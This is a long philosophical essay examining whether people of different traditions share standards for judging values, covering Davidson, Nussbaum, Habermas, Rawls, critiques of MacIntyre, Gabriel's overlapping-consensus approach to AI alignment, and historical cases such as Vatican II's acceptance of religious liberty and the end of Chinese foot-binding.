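Rorty thinks people can justify a value only to those who already share enough of their standards. How this affects a vote among people of many traditions depends on how much they share, and several philosophers think they share a great deal. Donald Davidson thinks people need common standards to understand each other, Martha Nussbaum thinks such standards come from the problems every human life brings, and Jürgen Habermas thinks they are built into the act of arguing. John Rawls thinks people can agree on political principles for reasons drawn from their own traditions. Of these four, only Habermas comes close to claiming an independent standard.

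### What it takes to understand anyone

Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that if another people's way of thinking were wholly different from ours, we could have no evidence that they were thinking at all.

Suppose you are watching boats with a friend. A ketch sails by, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both have two masts and are easy to confuse, so he may have made a mistake. But if he has good eyes and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You work out what his word means by assuming that he is right about the boat.

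Interpreting an unknown language works the same way, with less evidence. You can observe which sentences people accept as true, and when. But you don't know what the sentences mean or what the people believe, and you can't work out either without the other. The only way to begin is to assume that they mostly believe what you would believe in their place. If they accept a sentence whenever rain is falling and reject it when the sky clears, you guess that it means "It is raining". Davidson calls this policy charity, but he doesn't think it is optional. To understand other people, he writes, "we must count them right in most matters". If your translations make them wrong about nearly everything, you have probably translated badly.

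Davidson notices that writers who describe alien ways of thinking do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf said nobody could "calibrate" Hopi with English, and then explained in English what Hopi sentences meant. Kuhn describes past science in the vocabulary of the science that replaced it.

In effect, Davidson defends very general shared standards, but he denies that there is any neutral ground from which to compare ways of thinking. He also declines to say that all humanity has a single way of thinking, because he doesn't think we can make sense of counting ways of thinking.

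MacIntyre could reply that he needs only a partial failure of translation. Davidson anticipated this reply. He grants that translation can fail in places while mostly succeeding, but he argues that nothing then forces us to say that the other people have different concepts rather than different opinions. MacIntyre can concede much of this. Cooper (2015) points out in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* that MacIntyre claims only that people can't translate certain things at a certain stage.

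A better reply is that MacIntyre's argument doesn't depend on a failure of translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* distinguishes being unable to understand a tradition from lacking shared standards for settling a dispute with it. Someone who has lived in two communities may understand both perfectly and still have no way to decide between them. Davidson's argument leaves this possibility open, because it requires agreement only on most beliefs, and most beliefs are about ordinary matters. Two parents may agree that the boy is ten, that the homework is due tomorrow, that tired children learn badly and thousands of other things, and still disagree about whether his wish to play is a reason to let him.

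Some philosophers have extended the principle of charity to morals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cooper argued in 1978 that we can recognise other people's beliefs as moral only if they concern things like welfare, happiness, suffering and security. That seems roughly right, but people can share a value and give it very different weight. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, the dying disciple Cengzi asks his students to look at his hands and feet. He has kept his body whole all his life because his parents gave it to him, and he can only now be sure that he has done his duty. Most Americans also think they owe their parents gratitude, but few would think they had failed their parents by breaking an arm.

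This is awkward for anyone who hopes charity will help raters. Raters have to say which of two values is wiser, and people who recognise both values can still disagree about that.

### Common problems and rival answers

In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) looks for common ground in what people have to deal with. She starts from the way Aristotle introduces his list of virtues. Aristotle first picks out an area of life in which nearly everyone has to act somehow, and then asks what it would be to act well there. For instance, nobody can avoid having some attitude to death, and "courage" is initially just the name for whatever disposition handles the fear of death well.

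She compares this with the word "thunder". People heard a noise in the clouds and gave it a name before anyone knew what it was. Some said that Zeus made it, and scientists later gave a better explanation, but both were talking about the same noise. In the same way, Nussbaum thinks, people who disagree about courage are giving rival accounts of one thing. She calls the starting definition thin and the full account thick. (Walzer uses the same pair of words for two kinds of morality.)

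Nussbaum finds eleven such spheres in Aristotle, among them the distribution of limited resources, where the virtue is justice. For several of the others she describes rival answers:

| What people have to deal with | Aristotle's name for doing it well | Rival answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of serious harm, above all death | Courage | Going about armed with a sword; a more inward courage in the service of one's city |
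| Bodily appetites | Moderation | Plato's asceticism; appropriate enjoyment |
| Slights and injuries | Mildness of temper | The quick anger that many Greek men admired; a limited and controlled anger |
| One's own worth | Greatness of soul | A Greek gentleman's high opinion of himself; Christian humility |

If this is right, people can criticise a custom without simply preferring their own. Aristotle mentions an old law in the Greek city of Cyme, under which a man was guilty of murder if his accuser could produce enough of the accuser's own relatives as witnesses. He calls such customs extremely stupid. Cyme's citizens were trying to deal justly with killings, as people in other cities were, but they did it badly.

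But common problems needn't have a single solution. Nussbaum raises this difficulty herself, and notes that it weakens the comparison with thunder. People who hear thunder hear the thing they want to explain, but people who fear death experience only the situation that calls for courage, and there may be more than one good way to respond to it. She answers that the debate may leave several acceptable accounts, and that eliminating the bad ones would still be very valuable. That is sensible, but Cyme's law is an easy case. "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity" would probably both survive, so the raters would be no closer to judging which is wiser.

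### Nussbaum on MacIntyre and authority

In her review of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* for The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum argues that MacIntyre doesn't support his claim that Aquinas's tradition proved its superiority by argument. She says he explains why Augustinians gained by borrowing from Aristotle, but never why someone content with Aristotle should have moved towards Augustine, so his account helps only readers who are already Christians.

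The step is large because Augustine believed in original sin, the doctrine that the human will is disobedient to God's law from the start. Aristotle thought that people are naturally drawn to virtue and that most can live good lives with enough education, material support and effort. Nussbaum says he would have found the doctrine of original sin crazy.

Nussbaum suspects that MacIntyre closes the gap by appealing to authority. He thinks Edinburgh was right to refuse Hume a chair in philosophy because Hume didn't share its religious beliefs. On her reading, he also wants the Church to set limits to debate, which people should accept because they are sinful and need restraint. She calls the circularity of this argument "breathtaking", since the reason for thinking people so sinful seems to be that the Church secured agreement that they are.

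MacIntyre has a partial answer. Aristotle couldn't fully explain why people do what they know to be worse, which gives his followers a reason to consider Augustine's account of the will. But they can admit this problem without accepting original sin, let alone a religious test for professors. Nussbaum is also surely right that enforced agreement is poor evidence for a principle, as when a university appoints only professors who accept it.

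None of this refutes MacIntyre's thesis about standards, because he could give up every appeal to Church authority and still hold that people always reason from within some tradition. Nussbaum answers the thesis with an alternative, a debate about the good life that starts from shared experience and needs no authority to keep order. She doesn't expect everyone to end up agreeing. Aristotle, as she reads him, thought that hungry, badly educated or tyrannised people may be unable to listen to a good argument, and that the remedy is food, schooling and decent government.

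### Do traditions divide life in the same way?

The stronger objection to Nussbaum, which she also takes seriously, is that culture shapes the problems as well as the answers. Michel Foucault argued that the ancient Greeks treated sexual desire much like hunger and thirst, as something to master, and attached little moral importance to whether a man's partner was male or female. A modern debate about homosexuality therefore doesn't simply continue a Greek one.

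Nussbaum concedes that there is "no Archimedean point" and no experience free of interpretation, but she thinks relativists understate how much human experience overlaps. She points out that bodies need much the same food everywhere, that all humans begin as hungry and helpless babies, and that people from different countries can discuss hunger as a common problem. Modern audiences can also be moved by Sophocles' *Antigone*, even though its ideas of death and womanhood are strange to them. She therefore defends a shared standard and calls the results objective, but says that the standards for criticising a way of life must come "from inside human life".

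Her examples work best for hunger and pain, and less well for Cengzi's hands and feet. Aristotle's spheres include appetite, property and anger, and it isn't obvious which of them covers an injury to one's own body as a wrong to one's parents. Gifts are another difficult case. Aristotle discusses giving under the handling of property, so he would ask whether the giver was generous. Confucius cared about the gift's place in ritual. The *Analects* records that he didn't bow when a friend gave him something as valuable as a horse or a cart, but did bow for sacrificial meat.

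Nussbaum can reply that Greeks and Chinese both had bodies, parents and gifts, and that she allows anyone to add to her list or subtract from it. That is enough for a conversation but less helpful for a vote, because how people classify a problem affects which answer looks wise. Curiosity is a promising answer if the boy's homework is a problem about motivation, but it hardly counts as one if the problem is what a son owes his father.

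Confucians and Aristotelians may have something else in common, despite MacIntyre's doubts. Slingerland accepts that their virtues differ, but finds that they agree about how people acquire them. In both traditions, learners train for years in practices handed down to them until they act well willingly. Someone who has mastered the practices can then judge when a rule should change. For example, Confucius accepted silk ceremonial caps in place of the prescribed hemp because they were more frugal. But when most people began to bow at the top of the stairs, he thought it arrogant and went on bowing at the bottom.

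This gives the two traditions a standard that each can accept on its own grounds. Either could ask whether people who live by a value for many years come to act well without forcing themselves. A boy who does his homework only under threat has not reached that point, whichever tradition his parents belong to. In the *Analects*, Confucius refuses to teach a student who isn't already struggling to understand, which gives a Confucian parent a reason to care about curiosity.

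Not everyone shares this standard, though. Slingerland contrasts both traditions with Kant, who held that truly moral action comes from duty rather than inclination. A Kantian could admire the boy who dislikes every minute of his homework but does it because he ought to.

### What people accept when they argue

In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tries to find standards that neither a Kantian nor a Confucian could reject, because both rely on them whenever they argue.

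Keeping tenants out of a meeting may let a landlord impose a new rent, but it can't convince them that the rent is fair, because convincing people means giving them reasons that they are free to reject. Habermas thinks that anyone who seriously tries to convince others accepts certain rules, whether or not they notice. Everyone able to speak and act may take part. Anyone may question any claim, introduce a new one, or express their wishes and needs, and nobody may use force to stop them. Someone who argues against these rules is also trying to convince others, and so relies on them.

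Habermas derives a test from these rules and an idea of what it means to justify a norm. A norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences and side effects it would probably have for each person's interests if everyone followed it. Kant asked each of us to consider alone whether we could will a rule for everybody, but Habermas wants people to find out by actually talking to one another, because a landlord, for example, is a poor judge of what tenants can accept.

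If the argument works, the rules come as close to an independent standard as anything discussed so far, because they would be part of arguing itself rather than products of Europe or liberalism. They describe an even-handed procedure, and any norms people agree on by following it would be shared standards.

Critics reply that the rules favour cultures that prize argument among equals. In MacIntyre's chess story, the child has to trust the teacher before the child can tell a good move from a bad one. A monastery or a Confucian school may hold that beginners haven't yet earned the right to question everything, and that their objections don't deserve the same hearing as a master's. Its members give reasons, but they don't think this commits them to letting everyone join the argument. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who is sympathetic to Habermas, accepts that his rules already contain substantial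 moral ideas of equal respect.

Habermas can answer that he is describing what it takes to justify a norm, not how a monastery should run its daily life. If the abbot wants to show an outsider that the monastery's rule is right, he can't do it by silencing the outsider. This seems a good answer within the debate itself. But someone can treat others as equals in a debate and treat them as inferiors afterwards. Habermas needs a further reason why the rules of debate should govern the rest of life, and people whose tradition values debate less will want to hear it.

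Even if he has one, Habermas's test may not apply to votes about wisdom. He separates questions of justice, which concern what everyone can accept, from questions about the good life, which he thinks people can discuss rationally only against the background of a particular way of life or a particular person's history. His test could apply to a rule against beating children. But the claim that curiosity is wiser than discipline when a child lacks motivation looks much more like a judgment about the good life, so here Habermas is closer to MacIntyre than his defense of universal standards would suggest.

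The trial was also very different from the kind of discussion Habermas has in mind. Raters voted on stories without first having to answer one another's objections, and ten-year-olds had no vote, even though they are affected by how parents get them to do homework.

### Agreeing for different reasons

Rawls tried to do without any foundation that everyone must accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he starts by observing that intelligent and sincere people in a free society go on disagreeing about religion and the good life. He thinks the evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, and their experiences differ, so their disagreement isn't a sign that someone has reasoned badly. If a state based its laws on one of these views, it would have to use force to make everyone else comply.

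Rawls therefore looks for political principles that people with different views can each endorse for their own reasons, which he calls an overlapping consensus. A Protestant may support freedom of religion because she thinks God wants only faith that is freely chosen. A follower of Kant may support it because he values autonomy, and a third person because it best fits the many separate things she cares about. They needn't agree on why the principle is right, and they don't have to treat it as a compromise, since each thinks it is correct.

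Rawls distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a truce. In the sixteenth century, many Catholics and Protestants tolerated one another only because neither side could win, and either side would have stopped if it had grown strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people keep supporting a shared principle when the balance of power changes, because their own beliefs give them a reason to.

This is a shared standard in the sense used here, and MacIntyre could accept that such standards exist. But he would object that liberal standards again determine who may take part. Rawls's consensus has to include only "reasonable" doctrines, and for him reasonable people are willing to cooperate on fair terms with others as free equals, and accept that others can disagree with them without being foolish or wicked. Someone who thinks the state should enforce God's revealed law doesn't qualify.

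Rawls could admit much of this. He drew his ideas from the public culture of constitutional democracies, and he didn't claim to have a proof that would persuade a theocrat. He wanted to show that people who disagree about nearly everything else can support the same constitution without giving up their beliefs. This is a narrower claim than saying we can be neutral between all traditions, and it is much easier to defend.

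Rawls's claim is also about politics. He limits the consensus mainly to basic rights and the main terms of social cooperation, and leaves the question of how to live to each person's religion or philosophy. For example, some religious groups want to bring up their children apart from the modern world. Rawls thinks the state may require these children to learn their constitutional rights, so that they know, for instance, that leaving their religion is not a crime. But it shouldn't aim to foster autonomy or individuality in them, as a follower of Kant or Mill might wish. A state that followed Rawls would therefore not rank curiosity above discipline.

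People from different traditions could probably still reach an overlapping consensus on some arrows in a moral graph, each for their own reasons and without compromising. When a boy has lost all interest in his work, for example, a liberal parent may think curiosity is wiser than discipline because the boy will one day choose his own life. A Confucian parent may agree because a teacher can do little with a pupil who isn't trying to understand.

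But such agreement may not extend far beyond the case that produced it. Suppose the boy is now eighteen and wants to study astronomy, while his parents need him in the family shop. The liberal's reason still supports curiosity. The Confucian's reason was about how to learn, so it doesn't give a son grounds to leave. Rawls's citizens can live with differences like this because their constitution doesn't have to settle them, but a ranking of values used for advice about how to live must either address them or leave them out.

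### Overlapping consensus in AI alignment

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) brought Rawls's idea into the debate about which values AI systems should follow. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if developers found that theory, they couldn't convince everyone of it and would be imposing it on the rest.

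One of Gabriel's candidates is human rights, which many governments had already accepted as worded in the Universal Declaration of 1948. People have defended such rights on African, Islamic, Confucian and Western grounds, much as Rawls's citizens support one constitution for different reasons. But Gabriel sees a trade-off, because rights against violence and interference have wide support but settle few questions. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance on what to aim for, but fewer people accept them.

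Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 codes that converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what those principles meant. Few of the codes came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". If agreement gets harder as principles give more guidance, it should be even harder to agree on which value is wiser, because that judgment is meant to guide particular decisions, such as what a parent does on a given evening.

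Later work has mostly kept Gabriel's aim and looked for other ways to reach it. In 2023 Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own position. They used a game in which an AI assistant could help a group gather wood. People who didn't know how well placed they would be told the assistant to help the worst-off member more often than people who did know. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that an AI system should follow principles that come out of fair processes, because developers owe a justification to everyone the system affects.

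In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues relax the demand for agreement. They propose, among other things, a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A parent who asked it about homework would get the case for both discipline and curiosity, and raters wouldn't have to rank the two. Somebody would still have to decide which answers were reasonable.

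## Whether the denial of neutral standards refutes itself

Davidson, Nussbaum, Habermas and Rawls look for common ground outside MacIntyre's theory. Some of MacIntyre's critics think his own account of how one tradition defeats another supplies that common ground, and so contradicts his denial of neutral standards.

A quick version of the charge is that MacIntyre seems to need a viewpoint outside every tradition to say that nobody can have one. MacIntyre had used much the same argument against relativists. He wrote in 1988 that they have to speak from neutral ground when they say that each tradition is right only by its own standards. Haldane replied that they don't, because people can notice from within their own tradition that others reason differently, and decide that relativism explains this best. According to Legenhausen's *Book Review*, an assessment of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?*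 for an Islamic journal, MacIntyre accepted the point and agreed that his argument needed amending.

Haldane's reply also works for MacIntyre, who can say as a Thomist that everyone reasons from within some tradition, just as someone can say in English that everyone who speaks uses some language. MacIntyre's rules for comparing traditions are harder to defend this way, because he thinks they show why people in other traditions should change their minds.

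### The dilemma

The more serious objection runs as follows:

1. MacIntyre gives rules for comparing traditions. If one tradition is in an epistemological crisis, and a rival can explain that crisis without suffering a similar one, members of the first tradition should accept that the rival is rationally superior.
2. These rules hold either for members of every tradition or only for members of MacIntyre's own.
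3. If they hold for members of every tradition, they are a neutral standard, and MacIntyre is wrong to say that there isn't one.
4. If they hold only for members of his own tradition, they give nobody else a reason to accept defeat, and relativism returns.
5. So MacIntyre must give up either his denial of neutral standards or his answer to relativism.

Several critics have raised versions of this dilemma, and Seipel (2015) defends MacIntyre against them in *In defense of the rationality of traditions*. In *Alasdair MacIntyre's "rationality of traditions" and tradition-transcendental standards of justification*, Herdt (1998) argues that the rules amount to a universal principle, which people can state without mentioning any particular dispute and can validly use outside the tradition where it arose. She writes that MacIntyre "proved himself a liberal" in offering it, just where his attack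 on liberalism was most specific.

MacIntyre is open to this objection because he argued from history. He said that philosophers since the Enlightenment have repeatedly failed to find a standard independent of traditions that all rational people accept. *Reasonably Traditional* (Lott, 2002) points out that he never said the idea of such a standard contradicts itself. A single success would undo his historical argument, and Herdt thinks his own principle is one. But like Kant's principles, it hasn't won everyone's agreement. To count as a success, it would have to be something people already rely on, whether or not they have agreed to it.

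Herdt suggests that MacIntyre try to show this. She grants that the principle depends on traditions in some ways. Its concepts have a history, and anyone who applies it has to start from their own situation. They also need enough imagination to see a problem as their rivals do, a virtue she thinks grew out of the liberalism MacIntyre attacks. But he could still offer a transcendental argument, which tries to show what people must already accept to do something they plainly do. If every tradition of enquiry relies on the principle simply by enquiring, people could learn all their standards inside traditions and still have this one in common. This third option would let MacIntyre escape the dilemma.

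### A claim about everyone, justified in one place

Lott thinks MacIntyre can avoid the contradiction without it. He first asks what kind of contradiction Herdt has found. A claim can contradict itself, as when someone says that a figure has four sides and only three. A person can also contradict a claim by making it, as when someone says in English that they have never uttered a word of English. That claim could be true of somebody else, but nobody can truthfully make it about themselves in English. Lott takes Herdt's charge to be of this second kind. MacIntyre's theory may be consistent, but if it is right, he seems not to be entitled to assert it about everyone.

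Lott answers that a claim can be about everyone even if its justification comes from one tradition. In 1847, for example, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers in his Vienna clinic died of childbed fever once the staff washed their hands in a chlorine solution. His claim was about mothers everywhere, although his evidence came from one hospital. MacIntyre's principle can likewise apply to members of every tradition, even though his justification for it comes from the history of Aristotelian and Thomist thought.

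This answer works only if truth is more than justification. If "true" just meant "justified by our standards", a claim justified in only one tradition would be true only there. Grant's *Thomist or Relativist?* gives MacIntyre's reasons for rejecting that view. One is that people can be justified and wrong, as jurors are when good evidence leads them to convict an innocent man. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam tried to allow for this by defining truth as what people would be justified in believing under ideal conditions, but he doubted that anyone could even sketch a theory of such justification. MacIntyre also thinks this approach reverses the order of explanation, since we understand what people are doing when they justify a belief only because we know they are trying to find out what is true.

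Following Aquinas, MacIntyre holds that a belief is true when the mind conforms to the thing it is thinking about. Haldane doubted that this was compatible with MacIntyre's view that the standards of reasoning exist only within traditions. He asked how truth could then reach beyond them. Grant replies that truth depends on the objects of belief. For example, whether a defendant was in a house on a certain night doesn't depend on how any court weighs the evidence. For moral claims, though, this reply works only if there are facts about how people should live, which a follower of Hume might deny.

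In a 1994 essay, MacIntyre wrote that anyone who claims that a moral view is true must believe in standards of justification "as such", not just the standards of a particular standpoint. This sounds like the independent standard he had denied. On Grant's more modest reading, people who think their beliefs are true must also think their standards are the right ones, but they can accept that those standards belong to one tradition. This reading makes MacIntyre consistent, but it doesn't help anyone judge between traditions, since the members of each will think their own standards are right.

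### Why should an outsider care?

Semmelweis had an advantage over MacIntyre, because the many doctors who resisted his claim already agreed that it was better if fewer mothers died. People outside MacIntyre's tradition may not agree with him about what counts as a reason. Lott says that their support for the principle will depend on the standing of the wider tradition it belongs to. If so, they would have to think well of Thomism before they had a reason to use the test that might show its merits.

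Lott could reply that people can follow a principle without believing any theory about it. If a patient's treatment keeps failing, and a second doctor can explain why and offer something better, the patient has a reason to switch even without a view on when people in general should change doctors. Likewise, the families in the hypothetical valley who gave up vengeance did so to keep their sons alive. MacIntyre's principle describes how such people reason, but they don't need it as a premise. But this reply assumes that people in every tradition already reason this way, which is what Herdt asked MacIntyre to show.

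MacIntyre may already have accepted something like her third option. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* he treats the rationality of a tradition's enquiry as depending largely on its progress through definite stages. If he meant this to describe enquiry in general, his account of crisis and recovery applies to every tradition. Confucians would then already have used the principle in their own debates and wouldn't have to borrow it from Thomists.

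### How much enquiry presupposes

A defender of the third option might argue that to enquire is to try to find something out, which people can fail to do. People who saw no difference between solving a problem and leaving it unsolved wouldn't be enquiring, so members of any tradition of enquiry have a reason of their own to care when their methods stop working. *Beyond Relativism*, a comparison of MacIntyre and Rorty, finds a similar basis in MacIntyre's work, since he treats incoherence as bad in general and the pursuit of truth as good in general. The argument resembles Habermas's appeal to what people accept when they argue, but it commits people to less, since monks, for example, can care about their order's failures without letting novices question the abbot.

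Even if the argument succeeds, it supports something weaker than Herdt's principle that members of a failing tradition should acknowledge that their rival is superior. They could instead repair their own tradition, or borrow one idea and keep everything else. In the 1870s, for example, Japan's government hired foreign engineers and lawyers without asking anyone to become a Christian. Enquiry seems to require only that members of a tradition respond to its failures, whether by solving the problem, learning from a rival, or explaining why it was never a problem.

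This may still be too easy. Grant asks why any tradition should ever fail by its own standards, when its members can interpret any event to fit their beliefs. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described how the Azande of central Africa consulted an oracle by giving poison to chickens. When two answers conflicted, they could blame bad poison, a broken taboo, or interference by witchcraft, and they went on trusting the oracle.

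Grant thinks MacIntyre needs Aquinas's theory of knowledge, in which the things people think about shape their thoughts. If that is right, beliefs that don't fit reality will tend to cause problems for the people who hold them. Grant admits that this influence is very mysterious and that nobody can observe it by looking inward. People who reject Aquinas's theory can accept a plainer version, since crops fail and children fall ill whatever anyone believes about them. A farmer whose forecast was wrong learns this by autumn. Mistaken values are harder to detect this way, because parents with a mistaken ideal of childhood may never see anything that they would call a failure.

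MacIntyre can accept such a thin standard without refuting himself. He denied that people outside all traditions have sufficient resources for enquiry, but he didn't deny that traditions have things in common. People need a tradition to determine what counts as a failure, so someone without one could accept the demand that people answer for failures but would have nothing to apply it to. Traditions can therefore share the demand even though applying it depends on having a tradition. The dilemma wrongly assumes that any rule that holds for everyone must be neutral in the sense MacIntyre denied. But he overstated his case when he wrote that there are "rationalities rather than rationality", because these rationalities share at least this demand.

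Kuna (2005), in *MacIntyre on Tradition, Rationality, and Relativism*, goes further and calls MacIntyre a consistent universalist, who thinks people can argue from particular starting points towards truths that hold for everyone. This fairly describes MacIntyre's view of truth, but it would be misleading if it suggested that everyone already has standards that would lead them to the same conclusions.

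### A Muslim philosopher uses the method

If the standard is shared, people who aren't Thomists should be able to use it. Lutz allows for this by separating MacIntyre's general theory of how traditions reason from his Thomist ethics. Legenhausen, an American philosopher who converted to Islam, accepts much of the general theory and applies it to Islamic thought.

Legenhausen describes a deadlock among Muslim intellectuals. Some are so impressed by Western thought that they deny that Islam asserts any absolute truths people can grasp. Others insist that its basic truths are self-evident, but this does not persuade people who find different things self-evident. He thinks MacIntyre offers a way out. Muslims can hope to defend the truths of Islam rationally only if they develop their own intellectual traditions until they can explain both the successes and the failures of their rivals.

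Legenhausen then applies the method to MacIntyre's own religion. In his first book, written when he was twenty-three, MacIntyre criticised Christianity for its dogmatism and for accommodating itself to the existing order, even a tyrannical one. Legenhausen finds no answer to these criticisms in the 1988 book, and complains that MacIntyre's writings ignore Islam. He argues that Muslims have kept their hope for justice in this world and that Islam has had nothing like Galileo's encounter with the Inquisition, though he admits that people have done terrible things in Islam's name. He concludes that MacIntyre's work defends Islam better than it defends Christianity.

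A Catholic could dispute the history, for example by pointing out that the Ottoman sultan had Istanbul's new observatory demolished in 1580, reportedly on religious advice. But both sides would still accept that a tradition should answer for its failures, and would be arguing about how well each has done so. This is some evidence that people can use the standard outside Thomism, although it comes from one reader who also knows Western philosophy well. The standard also settles little by itself, since a Catholic and a Muslim can both apply it and each conclude that their own tradition does better.

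Members of rival traditions might make progress by continuing to argue. According to Legenhausen, MacIntyre thinks they should look for common standards even where none exist yet. If so, two traditions may be able to share more standards than they do now.

### What a rater could conclude

In many countries, families ask doctors not to tell a dying parent the diagnosis. Suppose one family does this to spare their father fear, but he guesses anyway and lies awake, afraid and unable to talk about it. Hiding the truth has then failed to do what the family wanted. Someone who values telling the truth gently could explain that it failed because he could tell from the silence that the news was bad. If he would be less afraid after a gentle conversation, a rater from almost any tradition could conclude that telling the truth is wiser in this family's situation, without deciding whether honesty matters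 more than peace of mind.

But suppose another family hides the diagnosis because they believe serious decisions belong to the family as a whole. They would be sorry that their father was afraid, but his fear wouldn't show that they had failed at what they were trying to do. A rater could still think telling him would be wiser, but would need another reason, which the family might not accept.

A rater also can't use this standard to decide which purposes are worth having. A man who wants his wife to obey him may find that frightening her always works. To condemn him, a rater needs a moral belief about how people should treat each other. Many traditions may share that belief, but it doesn't follow from the demand that people answer for their failures.

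Raters would need to know about the failures of both values, since Herdt's principle requires that the rival not face a similar crisis. The transition story in the trial didn't mention how curiosity can fail people, such as by leading them to start ten projects and finish none. Raters who read only that story can say that discipline failed this narrator, but they can't yet say that curiosity would do better by the standards of people who value discipline.

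## Historical cases in which a tradition adopted a value it had opposed

Raters in the trial judged an invented change in one person's life. But whole communities have accepted values they once opposed, and some left records of their reasons. If replacing one value with another can be justified by standards that both sides accept, some of these records should show it.

The Catholic Church accepted religious liberty in 1965, after nineteenth-century popes had condemned it. Chinese families gave up binding their daughters' feet in the early twentieth century, after about a thousand years. In 1948, governments from many traditions adopted a single list of human rights. People gave reasons for all three changes, but each also has a less flattering explanation, such as weakness or a wish to imitate others.

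### The Catholic Church and religious liberty

In 1832 Pope Gregory XVI called it absurd to claim that everyone should have liberty of conscience. In 1864 Pius IX published the *Syllabus of Errors*, a list of eighty propositions he condemned. One was that states should no longer treat Catholicism as their only religion and exclude all other worship. Defenders of the popes' teaching often said that "error has no rights." In their view, a Catholic government might tolerate Protestant services to keep the peace, but Protestants had no right to hold them.

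On 7 December 1965 the Catholic bishops at the Second Vatican Council approved *Dignitatis Humanae* by 2,308 votes to 70. It declares that everyone has a right to religious freedom, and that states should write this right into their constitutions. Under the declaration, nobody may force a person to act against their religious beliefs or, within the limits of public order, stop them from acting on those beliefs. Even people who make no effort to find the truth keep this right.

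The bishops argued partly from reason that people have a duty to seek the truth about God and can't do so in a way that suits their nature if someone is coercing them. They also argued from Christian teaching that faith is a free act and so can't be forced, and they cited Jesus's parable in which the weeds are left to grow among the wheat until the harvest. They admitted that the Bible doesn't explicitly state a right to religious freedom.

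The council presented its acceptance of religious liberty as a development of the Church's own teaching, and said it left "untouched" the doctrine that individuals and societies have a moral duty towards the one true Church. John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit who helped draft the text, had argued that the nineteenth-century popes were fighting a particular kind of liberalism, which put the state above the Church and treated religion as mere opinion. On his view, the council could accept a liberty based on the duty to seek truth without contradicting the popes, who had rejected one based on indifference to truth.

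The French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre thought this was an excuse. He accused the council of contradicting earlier popes and giving in to the liberalism of the French Revolution. The texts partly support him. Pius IX condemned both a conclusion about what states should do and bad reasons for it. A government that banned Protestant worship could have cited him in 1864, but by 1966 it would have been violating the Church's teaching. The bishops also begin with the modern demand for freedom and only then search their tradition for support, which can look as if they chose their conclusion first.

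MacIntyre's continuity condition requires a tradition to keep its basic beliefs, but not every old conclusion. Catholics had long believed that faith must be free. Aquinas taught that nobody should force Jews or pagans to believe, but he also thought that rulers could compel heretics to keep the faith they had once accepted, and could execute those who refused. So the bishops' claim that the teaching against forced faith "has always stood firm" is fair for people outside the Church, but much less so for people who wanted to leave it. The council extended an old principle to people whom Catholics had long excluded from it. That is a large change, but a Catholic could reach it from beliefs Catholics already held, so it seems to meet MacIntyre's condition.

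The change also solved a problem that Catholics could recognise. After 1945, Poland's bishops were asking a communist government for freedoms that Spain's Catholic government denied to Protestants. The council adopted one rule for both countries.

It did less well on MacIntyre's remaining condition, which is to explain why the tradition couldn't solve the problem earlier. The bishops say only that Catholics had at times acted in ways hardly in accord with the Gospel. That admits misconduct but doesn't explain why popes who also believed that faith must be free had failed to draw the same conclusion. Murray's history partly explains that failure.

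A more cynical explanation is that the Church changed its mind when it lost power. The pope had lost his territories in Italy by 1870, communists later ruled tens of millions of Catholics, and American Catholics had done well without an official church. A weak church benefits from religious freedom. But this explanation fits Spain badly, because the Church there gave up a privilege it still had the power to keep. Franco's government, which had committed itself to following Catholic doctrine, gave other religions more freedom in 1967 because the council's teaching now called for it.

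Liberals and Catholics also shared a relevant standard. In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke argued that rulers can't save souls by force, because saving faith is an inward conviction. The bishops relied on nearly the same premise. Liberal pressure probably made them reexamine it, though it was already part of their own tradition.

The bishops' concession was fairly narrow, however. They accepted a rule about what governments may do, but they didn't conclude that choosing one's own religion is wiser than obeying the true one. They still taught that everyone who finds the truth must hold to it.

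### The end of foot-binding

When a Chinese girl was about six to eight, her family bent the four smaller toes of each foot under the sole, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) reports in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that perhaps one girl in ten died. Survivors were largely housebound. Families usually said they did it to secure a proper marriage for the girl.

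China's Manchu conquerors banned footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847, but families ignored both bans. The practice later ended within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899, and to zero by 1919.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah explains China's turn against foot-binding mainly by national honour. In 1898 Kang Youwei, a Confucian scholar and official, wrote to the emperor that nothing exposed China to so much ridicule as foot-binding. He added that Europeans and Americans were strong because their mothers did not have bound feet. Kang also had a more personal reason to oppose the practice, since his sisters' pain had distressed him, and he had refused to let anyone bind his daughters' feet.

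Appiah (2013), in *Citizenship Within and Across Nations*, stresses that the foreigners who influenced scholars like Kang respected Chinese civilisation. Timothy Richard, a Baptist missionary, studied the Confucian classics before he tried to persuade people trained in them. Mrs Archibald Little, who founded the Natural Foot Society in 1895, left out Christian arguments and reprinted Chinese officials' essays against foot-binding. Appiah contrasts them with the Church of Scotland, which in 1929 began a campaign against female genital cutting among the Kikuyu of Kenya. Many Kikuyu left the church, and the practice became a mark of resistance to colonial rule.

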